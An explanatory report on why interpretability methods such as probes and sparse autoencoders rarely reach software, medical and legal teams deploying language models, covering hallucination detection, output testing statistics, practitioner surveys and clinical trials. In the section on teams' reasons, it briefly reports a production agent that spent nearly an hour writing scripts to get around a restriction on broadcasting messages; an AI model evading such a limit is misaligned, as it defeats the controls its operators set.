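# Why interpretability findings rarely reach the software, medical and legal teams that deploy language models

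## Judging a language model by its outputs and by its internals

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. The model splits the text it receives into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, which use the weights to perform multiplications and additions. Each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token, and these intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the same weights for every user but computes new activations for each text. It uses the last layer's activations to compute how likely each possible next token is, then picks one and repeats the process.

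Developers design a language model's training process but do not choose its weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases do not. There are two ways to judge the resulting model. Input-output testing checks what the model returns for given inputs, while internal evidence comes from its weights or activations. Interpretability research tries to explain how models produce their outputs, and works mainly with internal evidence. It has become a large field, yet the people who build language models into software, medical and legal work rely almost entirely on input-output testing.

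A clinic might want a tool that reads a patient's notes and writes a short summary for the next doctor. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and an organisation that builds the model into the tool or uses the tool is a deployer. The clinic has most reason to fear an invented detail, which researchers call a hallucination. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a summary that contains "leg ultrasound negative" when nothing in the source supports it. A doctor who believes that line may stop looking for a blood clot.

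### Testing the summaries

The obvious test is to have the tool summarise some past patients' notes and ask clinicians to compare each summary with the original notes. The clinicians need a rule for what counts as a failure. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, uses a strict rule that counts a statement as hallucinated unless the note supports it explicitly and unambiguously. In its human study, raters saw the original note with two summaries, picked the one with more invented content, and rated the severity of the hallucinations in each from 1 to 5.

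Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this on a large scale for a related task, drafting the clinic note from a transcript of the consultation. They recruited 50 doctors. Two clinicians checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each, so this low rate per sentence still amounts to about 42 hallucinated sentences per hundred notes.

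The team also used these counts to improve its tool. One rewrite of the instructions cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 over 25 notes. Having the model extract the facts of the consultation before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under the ordinary procedure. The team learned this without examining the model's activations. Doctors' time is expensive, so a team may give some of the checking to an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to grade the summaries. This is still input-output testing, because the judge works from the text alone.

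### A probe on the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In the simplest kind, a token's score is p = σ(w · h + b). Here h is the token's list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the same length that the probe's builders fit to examples, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

To build a probe for the clinic's tool, a team would collect thousands of summaries in which people had marked every unsupported phrase. It would run each summary through the model with its source notes, save the activations, and fit w and b so that tokens inside the marked phrases scored near 1. The probe could then score each token as the model wrote it. The words "ultrasound negative" might score 0.9, and the screen could underline them for the doctor to check. This works only if copying a finding from the notes and making one up produce different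 activations, even when the two sentences read equally well.

There is decent evidence that a model's internals can help detect its errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models' internal activations to flag invented names, dates and citations during writing. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, their probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for an uncertainty measure that samples several answers and checks how far their meanings differ. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. However, their labels came from web searches, while a clinic needs to know whether a claim is supported by a particular patient's notes. A model could report a negative ultrasound that is plausible but doesn't appear in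 those notes.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested probes for detecting hallucinations in summaries of news articles. The best probe had an F1 score of 0.75, while a professional annotator scored 0.55 on the same task. F1 combines the share of hallucinated summaries caught with the share of flags that were correct.

A clinic whose tool runs on a closed model, available only through the developer's service, cannot record that model's activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead ran the source and the finished answer through a second, open model and used a probe on its activations to detect unsupported content. On summaries the AUC was between 0.770 and 0.838, the lowest of the three tasks they tried, and they make no claim for medicine or law. They also asked the same open models directly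 whether the answer contained anything unsupported. Over all tasks, these verdicts scored only 0.418 to 0.728, against 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes. That is a striking gap between the models' stated verdicts and the information in their activations, although the verdicts came from a single untuned prompt and a better one might have narrowed it. The method checks only finished text, so it offers no evidence about how the closed model came to write it.

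Rare errors are a problem for any detector. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, 1,000 sentences contain about 15 hallucinated ones. A probe that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound sentences would raise about 110 flags, of which 12 would be correct. A probe's flags also come without reasons. The probe in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucination, outputs only the probability that the answer is hallucinated.

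### Other internal methods, and two things that resemble them

A probe can only detect something its builders thought to look for. To find out what else the activations represent, researchers first examined single neurons (individual numbers in the list), but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One way to address this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a small number of active "features", many of which people can label. In the clinic's tool, one feature might be active wherever a test result is normal.

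Steering changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by weakening that feature to see whether the invented ultrasound disappears. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation, such as finding a test result in the notes and copying it into the summary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a method the researchers understood only afterwards.

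These outputs take expertise to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves", and it has tried to translate activations into plain language instead. In the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

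Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the components and computations behind a model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems. Post-hoc explanation tries to establish why a model made one particular decision. Its best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Applied to the clinic's summary, they might highlight "swollen calf" in the notes as contributing most to "leg ultrasound negative". That is useful, but it doesn't show what the model did with those words. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) class such scores as explanations of the link from input to output, and reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of how internal parts work.

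A model's written reasoning is also output, so reading it is different from examining the model's internals. Many models write out steps before they answer. The clinic's tool, for example, might write that the patient had a swollen leg and that the scan was clear. These steps can include a scan that never happened, just as the summary can. They can also be incomplete. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic describe an internal "workspace" in Claude whose contents do not all appear in what the model writes.

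### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the clinic tests 300 summaries and finds no failure at all. If the tool fails on a fraction p of summaries, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean tests, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. If the clinic produces 200 summaries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean two bad ones a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests.

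Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. The 450 notes that Asgari and colleagues checked came from only 25 transcripts, which they ran through 18 set-ups of the tool. If every note had been clean, the rule would give a bound of 3/450, or 0.7%. But a transcript that is easy for one set-up is probably easy for the others, and if there were only 25 independent cases, the bound would be 3/25, or 12%. The bound is also higher for subgroups, because they contain fewer cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide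 to drug-safety practice, applies the rule separately to groups such as age bands. If 30 of the clinic's 300 test patients were children, its bound for children is 3/30, or 10%.

If the test included no children, it gives no bound on the failure rate for them. The failure rate p depends on both the tool and its inputs, and the calculation assumes that future notes come from the same stream as the test notes. The bound no longer applies if the clinic opens a children's ward, changes its note template or starts scanning in handwritten letters, or if the developer replaces the model behind the tool. Few studies check how much such changes matter. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies in which only two had tested their system on data from an outside institution or population. The checklist also cites hallucination rates ranging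 from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The case for internal evidence is strongest for inputs that nobody has tested. Someone who knew how the tool comes to invent test results might be able to say which notes would cause it to do so, including kinds of notes that were never tested. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network includes predicting its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites early work that uses internal signals to predict errors on unfamiliar data. A more modest use is to have a probe score every live summary, including those from the new children's ward, whereas the original test covered only a sample from the old clinic.

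But a probe's accuracy on its own test set can also fail to carry over to new inputs. The probes that CH-Wang and colleagues built transferred poorly from one task to another. One that they trained on a model's real errors in news summaries scored 0.75 on other summaries with real errors, but 0.17 on summaries with errors that people had deliberately inserted. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to a second collection of summaries, the AUC fell to between 0.643 and 0.704. Obeso and colleagues had more success, and their probes for invented names and dates also detected wrong answers in mathematics. Transfer can fail partly because a probe finds a correlation. If most of the invented details in its training data concerned scans, it may have learned to detect mentions of scans and would miss an invented allergy. Only a finding about the mechanism itself, checked on new inputs,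 would avoid this problem.

### What it means for a finding to reach a field

An interpretability finding can reach a field such as medicine in three ways. Practitioners may read it. For example, a clinic's safety lead might come across a paper on hallucination probes and decide to have doctors double-check every scan result. Practitioners may also use a tool built on the finding, such as a summariser that underlines suspect phrases, perhaps without knowing what a probe is. Or the developer may use the finding to change how the model is trained, so that it invents fewer scans without anyone at the clinic deciding or noticing anything.

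Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable when its insights inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They count a decision as an action only if people would not have made it without those insights. By that standard, a finding that leads a developer to change how it trains a model is actionable even if no doctor ever hears of it, but a paper that a safety lead reads without changing any decision is not.

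Five things could explain why interpretability findings so rarely seem to reach the teams that deploy language models. Several could be true at once, and the mix could differ between software, medicine and law.

1. Output testing suffices. Doctors can compare a summary with the notes whether or not anyone understands the model. Calderon and Reichart give the case of a regulator who may only need to know that a system performs about equally well for two groups of people. If this is right, deployers ignore internal evidence because they have no use for it.

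2. Internal methods do not beat simpler ones. Deployers might want what a probe promises, but get as much from a better prompt, some fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) or an LLM judge, with less work.

3. Deployers lack access and tools. Most production teams use closed models, whose activations they cannot record. Those with open-weight models, which anyone can download, would still need suitable software and someone who knew how to use it.

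4. Nobody gains by carrying findings across. Turning a published probe into a dependable part of a clinic's tool is long and unglamorous work that may bring a researcher no paper and a vendor no sale. Orgad and colleagues list misaligned incentives among their barriers, beside weak methods and obstacles to deployment.

5. Findings do arrive, but unseen. The developer may already have used them to train the model or to monitor it, in which case a survey of deployers would miss them, and the clinic would have no way of telling from the summaries.

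## Interviews and surveys of software teams

One way to choose between these explanations is to ask people who build on language models how they check their work. Researchers have now asked several hundred of them, mostly in software companies. They consistently say that their teams judge the models' outputs, and the teams have decent reasons for doing so. The studies are much less useful for explaining why teams don't use evidence from inside the models, because researchers rarely asked about it.

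### How teams check what they build

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a study of agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a database. It draws on 306 survey responses and on interviews with the teams behind 20 such systems, all gathered between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned a system in production or in a pilot.

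Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed used closed models, and 14 (70%) used an off-the-shelf model without further training. Fifteen (75%) had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare the results.

Only 31 people answered the survey's question about checking. Of these, 23 (74%) used human review and 16 (52%) used an LLM judge. They weren't a random sample of agent builders, since Pan and colleagues found them through events about agents, an online course and professional networks. Even with a random sample of that size, the share of agent builders using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

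The abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" is also too strong. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system, so 74% is the share that used any human review. The interviews do suggest that teams rely mainly on human review. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge paired it with human reviewers. In an insurance-claims system and an assistant for cloud engineers, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the others.

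Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 to learn what this checking involves day to day. The practitioners worked for organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies, in fields including health care, law and education. Most built on models they accessed through a provider's service. Together, they described ten practices.

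| Practice | What teams do | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| "Vibe checks" | Try the system informally and notice what feels wrong | 12 |
| User feedback | Collect thumbs up or down, or watch people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Consult specialists, such as lawyers, throughout development | 15 |
| Automated tests | Run standard metrics or an LLM judge | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turn words like "useful" into something testable | 14 |
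| Choosing metrics | Pick a few numbers that the team can act on or explain | 14 |
| Building toolkits | Turn one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Reaching agreement | Hold workshops on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documentation | Record metrics, prompts and test data for later projects | 6 |
| Advocacy | Argue inside the company for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Only the top four rows are tests, and all four evaluate the system by its text or by people's reactions to it. The other rows cover deciding what to test and persuading colleagues to care. Interviewees trusted automated tests least. One called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their own product, and only three people used LLM judges. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for many fictional characters and marked each result in a giant spreadsheet, but still described the outcome as "based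 on vibes".

Microsoft has far more testing infrastructure than most of these companies, but its teams also did a lot of testing by hand. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people there and then emailed a survey to 12,878 others who had contributed to code that involved language models. Of the 332 responses (a response rate under 3%), only 182 went to the part about language models, where 76.6% reported spending manual effort on evaluation. That figure is a share of respondents, but van der Maden and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the share of their effort that Microsoft's teams spend on manual testing.

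Of the Microsoft respondents, 50.6% had tried LLM judges, and 65.6% agreed that such evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts. Some teams therefore used LLM judges for a first pass and had people check the verdicts. All the interviewed teams also released new features to a small group first and watched what happened.

A larger and more recent survey supports the same conclusion for small firms. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents 1,048 responses that the investment firm Amplify Partners gathered with the software companies Notion and Vercel. About 68% came from organisations with fewer than 100 people, and 64% of respondents had at most three years' experience with AI. Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026) lists human approval and limits on what agents can access as the two most common ways of controlling them. Teams monitored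 quality most in production, and 61% said agents failed or frustrated them most by hallucinating, a fault that researchers have built probes to detect.

### The reasons teams give

One reason software teams test outputs is that the models are opaque. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80, all of whom build agents for software engineering. One participant, who worked on a commercial coding agent, reasoned that because an agent is "a black box", "you must have strict evaluation" to steer its development. These engineers accept the opacity and work around it, whereas an interpretability researcher would see it as a reason to study the model's internals.

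Teams are also responsible for a whole product, and the model is only one part of it. Much of a product's reliability comes from limiting what the model can do. For example, one agent in the study by Pan and colleagues diagnoses faults in live systems but can only write reports, so an engineer has to make any repairs. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, though that figure is probably out of date. In the spring of 2026, an interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent in production that had spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% of respondents thought it effective to enforce such limits outside the prompt, through permissions and isolated environments, which work the same way whatever happens inside the model.

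Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a failure. An engineer at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that the hardest question was "What is a bug?", and that the team had argued about it many times. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, one chatbot team learned from a young Black woman that their product sounded patronising, which none of them had noticed. The team could not have learned this from the model's activations, because it depended on her own standard for what sounds patronising. A probe could be trained to detect this tone only after people like her had labelled examples.

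Output tests also remain usable when the model changes. Providers update closed models on their own schedule, so a product can get better or worse even when its builders change nothing, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". After an update, a team can rerun its stored questions and compare the answers. Fine-tuning is harder to carry over, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave this as a reason for avoiding it, since they would have to pay for it again with every new version. The same objection applies to a probe, which a team must rebuild when the model changes, though neither study reports anyone raising it about probes.

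Software teams have an advantage over medical and legal teams because a computer can check part of their work. The builders of a coding agent can compile and test its code in minutes, while the builders of the insurance system in the study by Pan and colleagues may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Output testing should therefore be more likely to suffice for code than for medical or legal work.

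Eighteen of the 20 agent builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. Old tests can reject a new and better solution. The same model with the same set-up can score differently on two runs, and then an engineer can't tell whether a low score reflects chance or a design flaw. One interviewee said public benchmarks lose their value within about three months because developers optimise for them. Running a full evaluation after every change costs too much.

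Many teams distrust output testing and use it because it is what they have, which counts against the strong version of the idea that it suffices. Still, the remedies they describe for bad evaluation are more output tests, such as private test sets, smaller units that are easier to judge, and measures of what happens after release. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 78.2% rated layered and constantly updated tests as effective.

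Privacy rules kept engineers at Microsoft from reading customers' conversations, so they could not tell when a feature was going wrong. Some teams had a language model read the conversations and report only a score, an approach that 24.8% of respondents to the survey by Nahar and colleagues had tried. A probe also seems suited to this job, because it could report a score without showing anyone the text, but Nahar and colleagues report no team that used one.

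### Tracing a failure to its cause

Testing can show that a product is bad without showing what to change. van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees had encountered it. One interviewee, faced with all the settings that might be responsible, asked "Which dials do I change?" Feedback such as "patronising" is too vague to show whether the problem lies in the instructions, the length of the replies or the whole design of the conversation. Precise scores can be just as hard to act on. Another team had decided to measure groundedness, the degree to which an answer rests on the customer's documents, but nobody could say what they would do if the score was 0.5.

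The number of combinations explains some of this. One interviewee described a fault that might come from any combination of six components. If each has just two settings, there are 2⁶ = 64 versions of the system to compare. The same version can answer differently each time, so a careful team might run each one 20 times and have 1,280 answers to check for a single question. Van der Maden and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time, which needs only seven versions (the original and six variants) but can miss faults that occur together.

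A customer might ask a file-storage service's support assistant how long the service keeps deleted files. The assistant might give the old limit of 90 days, even though the company cut it to 30 last spring.

The assistant is retrieval-based, meaning it looks things up before it answers. The company's software has split its help pages into short passages, and a small neural network called an embedding model has turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When the question arrives, the software turns it into a list in the same way and picks the five passages whose lists are closest. It pastes them into a prompt with the company's standing instructions and the question, and the language model writes the answer.

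The simplest possibility is that nobody updated the help page. In that case, every component worked correctly and there is no fault in the model to find. The answer would also get full marks for groundedness, and the probes that Rathmayr and colleagues built should not flag it, because the source supports "90 days".

Someone may have updated the page, but an old announcement about the 90-day period outranks it and the new passage comes sixth. An engineer can find this by reading the list of retrieved passages. A researcher could study the internals of the embedding model, which is also a neural network, to learn why it ranked the new passage so low, but most teams would just remove the old announcement. The software may also have found the right passage but cut off its last sentence to fit a length limit, which an engineer could see by reading the complete prompt.

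If the prompt clearly contained "30 days" and the model still wrote 90, perhaps because it had learned the old figure in training, the fault lies in the model. An engineer can check this without looking inside the model, by changing the passage to say 45 days and asking again a few times. If the answers stay at 90 instead of changing to 45, the model is ignoring the passage. This test doesn't show why the model ignores it, or which of the thousands of other questions will have the same problem. Internal evidence might show this. A probe that could detect whether an answer came from the passage or from memory could also run on every live question, whereas the engineer's edit tests only one.

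Some assistants decide whether to search, and this one may have decided not to. The log would show that no search took place, but not why. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a probe that uses sparse-autoencoder features, taken just before the agent acts, to predict whether the step requires a tool. If the probe indicated that a search was needed and the agent still answered from memory, the model had the relevant information but did not act on it, so a firmer instruction might be enough. If the probe did not indicate that a search was needed, the model may have failed to recognise that the answer could have changed, and the team might do better to make the search compulsory.

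Three of the five faults lie outside the language model, and a team could find them by checking ordinary logs and the help page. Internal evidence could help with the other two, and would help most when faults combine. Suppose the new passage ranks sixth and the model also relies on its memory instead of the retrieved text. A team that fixes only the ranking will still see "90 days" and may wrongly conclude that retrieval was never the problem. A probe showing that the model doesn't use the passage would correct that mistake, but so would the 45-day edit, which doesn't require access to activations.

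One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that when bad results arrive late in a project, everyone decides to release the product anyway and deal with the problem later. Better diagnosis would not change that decision, so difficulty locating faults explains only part of the gap.

### Whether the researchers asked about interpretability

The question about methods in Pan and colleagues' published questionnaire offers fifteen named options, from expert review to grammar checks, and none involves activations. The nearest is "Internal Confidence Estimation", which covers scoring an answer by the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Some providers return those probabilities with the text, so a team can use them without examining any activations. The question had no space for writing in another method, so a team that used a probe could not have named it there.

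Interpretability appears by name in a question where respondents ranked five groups of concerns by importance. It shares a group called "Transparency and Governance" with bias, fairness and accountability. Only one of the 29 respondents (3%) put this group first. The most common first choice, at 38%, was the group that contains reliability. Someone who wanted to look inside a model to make it more reliable would still have put reliability first, so the result should not be read as a vote against interpretability. The questionnaire also defines interpretability as "Making decisions understandable to humans", which is closer to post-hoc explanation than to the study of a model's mechanisms. Pan and colleagues warn that a low rank means lower priority, not that a concern is unimportant or solved.

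The interviewees did care about understanding their systems when it came to prompts. They preferred hand-written ones, partly because they could read and control them, and only one of the 20 teams had explored automatic prompt optimisation.

The interview studies provide less evidence about interpretability. Van der Maden and colleagues covered current practices, challenges, changes over time, organisational factors and tools. Lyu and colleagues covered participants' backgrounds, their organisations, how they worked, what went wrong and what skills they needed, and ended with some open questions. Neither list includes interpretability. Interviewees could still have raised it, but neither paper reports that anyone did. However, Lyu and colleagues discuss only 11 of their 52 findings in detail.

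Nahar and colleagues came closest to asking whether teams use interpretability methods. They listed several kinds of responsible-AI evaluation, and 27.9% of respondents said they had adopted "transparency and explainability", the lowest figure for any named kind and well behind security (59.8%) and safety (55.9%). The paper doesn't explain what such an evaluation consists of. A team that checked whether its product told users the text was machine-written might reasonably have said yes, so the figure can't be taken as the share of teams using interpretability methods.

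Surveys with direct questions about explanations tend to reach a different population. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. One question was how they had evaluated the correctness of their explanations, which assumes that they had explanations to evaluate. Eighteen of them used inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. A team that needs a large language model can't use one of these instead. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), 37 practitioners rated researcher-supplied explanations of code tasks, so their ratings don't show what their own teams use.

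The lack of any mention of interpretability in these studies therefore does not show that software teams have rejected it. A team might have tried probes and dropped them, never heard of them, been unable to record activations, or used a model that its provider had already improved with probes. Teams in all four situations would probably give much the same answer when asked about current practice, so the studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

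Lack of access to model internals could by itself explain why the 17 teams with closed models in the study by Pan and colleagues did not mention interpretability. A researcher would learn more by asking the three teams with open models, and the five people Lyu and colleagues interviewed who train code models themselves, whether they had ever tried to record activations and what happened. These groups are the most likely to be able to do so.

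## Reviews and clinical trials in medicine

In medicine, an established way to judge a treatment that nobody fully understands is to give it to some patients and not to others, and compare what happens to them. A few research teams have now done this with language models, but most studies of medical language models test them only on exam questions and invented cases.

### From exam questions to patients

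*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu et al., 2024) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% tested a model on data from real patient care. The most common task was assessing medical knowledge (44.5%), for instance with questions from licensing exams. Almost all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy, while 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% measured calibration and uncertainty, such as whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. The review had no category for evidence from a model's internals, so it can't show how many studies examined them.

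Real patient data have since become more common. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published up to September 2025, and 1,048 of them (23%) used real patient data. The two reviews searched and sorted the literature differently, which may account for some of the rise from 5%. The other studies used simulated scenarios (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). Only 19 of the 4,609 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter had sample sizes below 30.

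Exams have also become less informative, because models now routinely outscore people on them. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, describe a shift towards benchmarks based on tasks from clinical practice. One of these, MedHELM, covers 121 tasks, from supporting clinical decisions to administration. *Accountability for large language models in health care* uses MedHELM to argue that near-perfect exam results don't establish readiness for clinical work, and says the evidence is too limited to justify delegating such work broadly.

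Researchers have changed the data they use more than what they measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reviewed 187 studies of eye medicine and found that 24.1% used real patient data. Accuracy was measured in 94.1% of the studies, but calibration and uncertainty in only 2.7%. The accuracy and calibration figures are close to those Bedi and colleagues found for medicine as a whole.

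### How a rubric scores an answer

A reply to a worried patient, unlike an answer to an exam question, can be good or bad in many ways, so OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics, lists of criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later benchmark that uses the same scoring formula. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

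*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring method. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things an answer should not contain. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all positive points on the list. Scores below 0 count as 0.

Suppose someone writes that their calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight, and asks what to do. A rubric for this question might look like this:

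| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | +10 | Yes |
| Asks about chest pain or breathlessness | +7 | No |
| Explains that the cause could be a blood clot | +5 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends massaging the calf | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 5 + 3 − 8 = 10 of 25 possible points, a score of 0.40. Without the advice to massage a possible clot, it would have scored 0.72. But an answer that met all five criteria, including the negative one for advising massage, would score 17/25 = 0.68, while a short, safe answer that only told the person in plain language to see a doctor that day would score 0.52. The total can therefore hide dangerous advice when the rest of the answer is helpful, so a clinic would want to see the negative criteria separately.

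The scores also depend on the judge. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the strictest physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed much more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but not when the medicine was uncertain. Better-written test cases might reduce some of the disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas could explain very little of it.

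Changing the judge can change a model's score substantially. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method of building clinical models, compares OpenAI's published scores for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with scores from other judges. On the full benchmark, Gemma-4-31B scored the model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published result, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored it 16.3 points higher. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on one set of criteria and more lenient on the rest, so no single correction would make the scores comparable, and comparisons between models are meaningful only when the same judge scores them.

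In April 2026 OpenAI published results on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when running in a workspace for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Without the workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so the workspace added about 11 points. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses.

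Rubrics are appealing in large part because they require only text. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. This grading did not require Google's cooperation, which a probe would have needed. But a rubric measures only whether an answer contains what physicians think it should, and finding out whether patients do better takes a study in a clinic.

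### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points during a visit. The officer, who makes every decision, then sees a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell they may open or ignore, or a red pop-up they must read before continuing.

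Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at Penda between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had used the tool, rated records from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

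In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and employed several of the authors, so independent confirmation would be useful. Language models' ratings of the same visits showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, so a study that relied only on an LLM judge would have overstated the effect.

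A randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation, with patients' health as its main outcome, followed almost at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

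Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool's absolute effect was probably between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

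The trial did confirm that the clinicians' work improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, with a similar gain for treatment plans. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation improved but rates of factual error stayed at about 26–36%.

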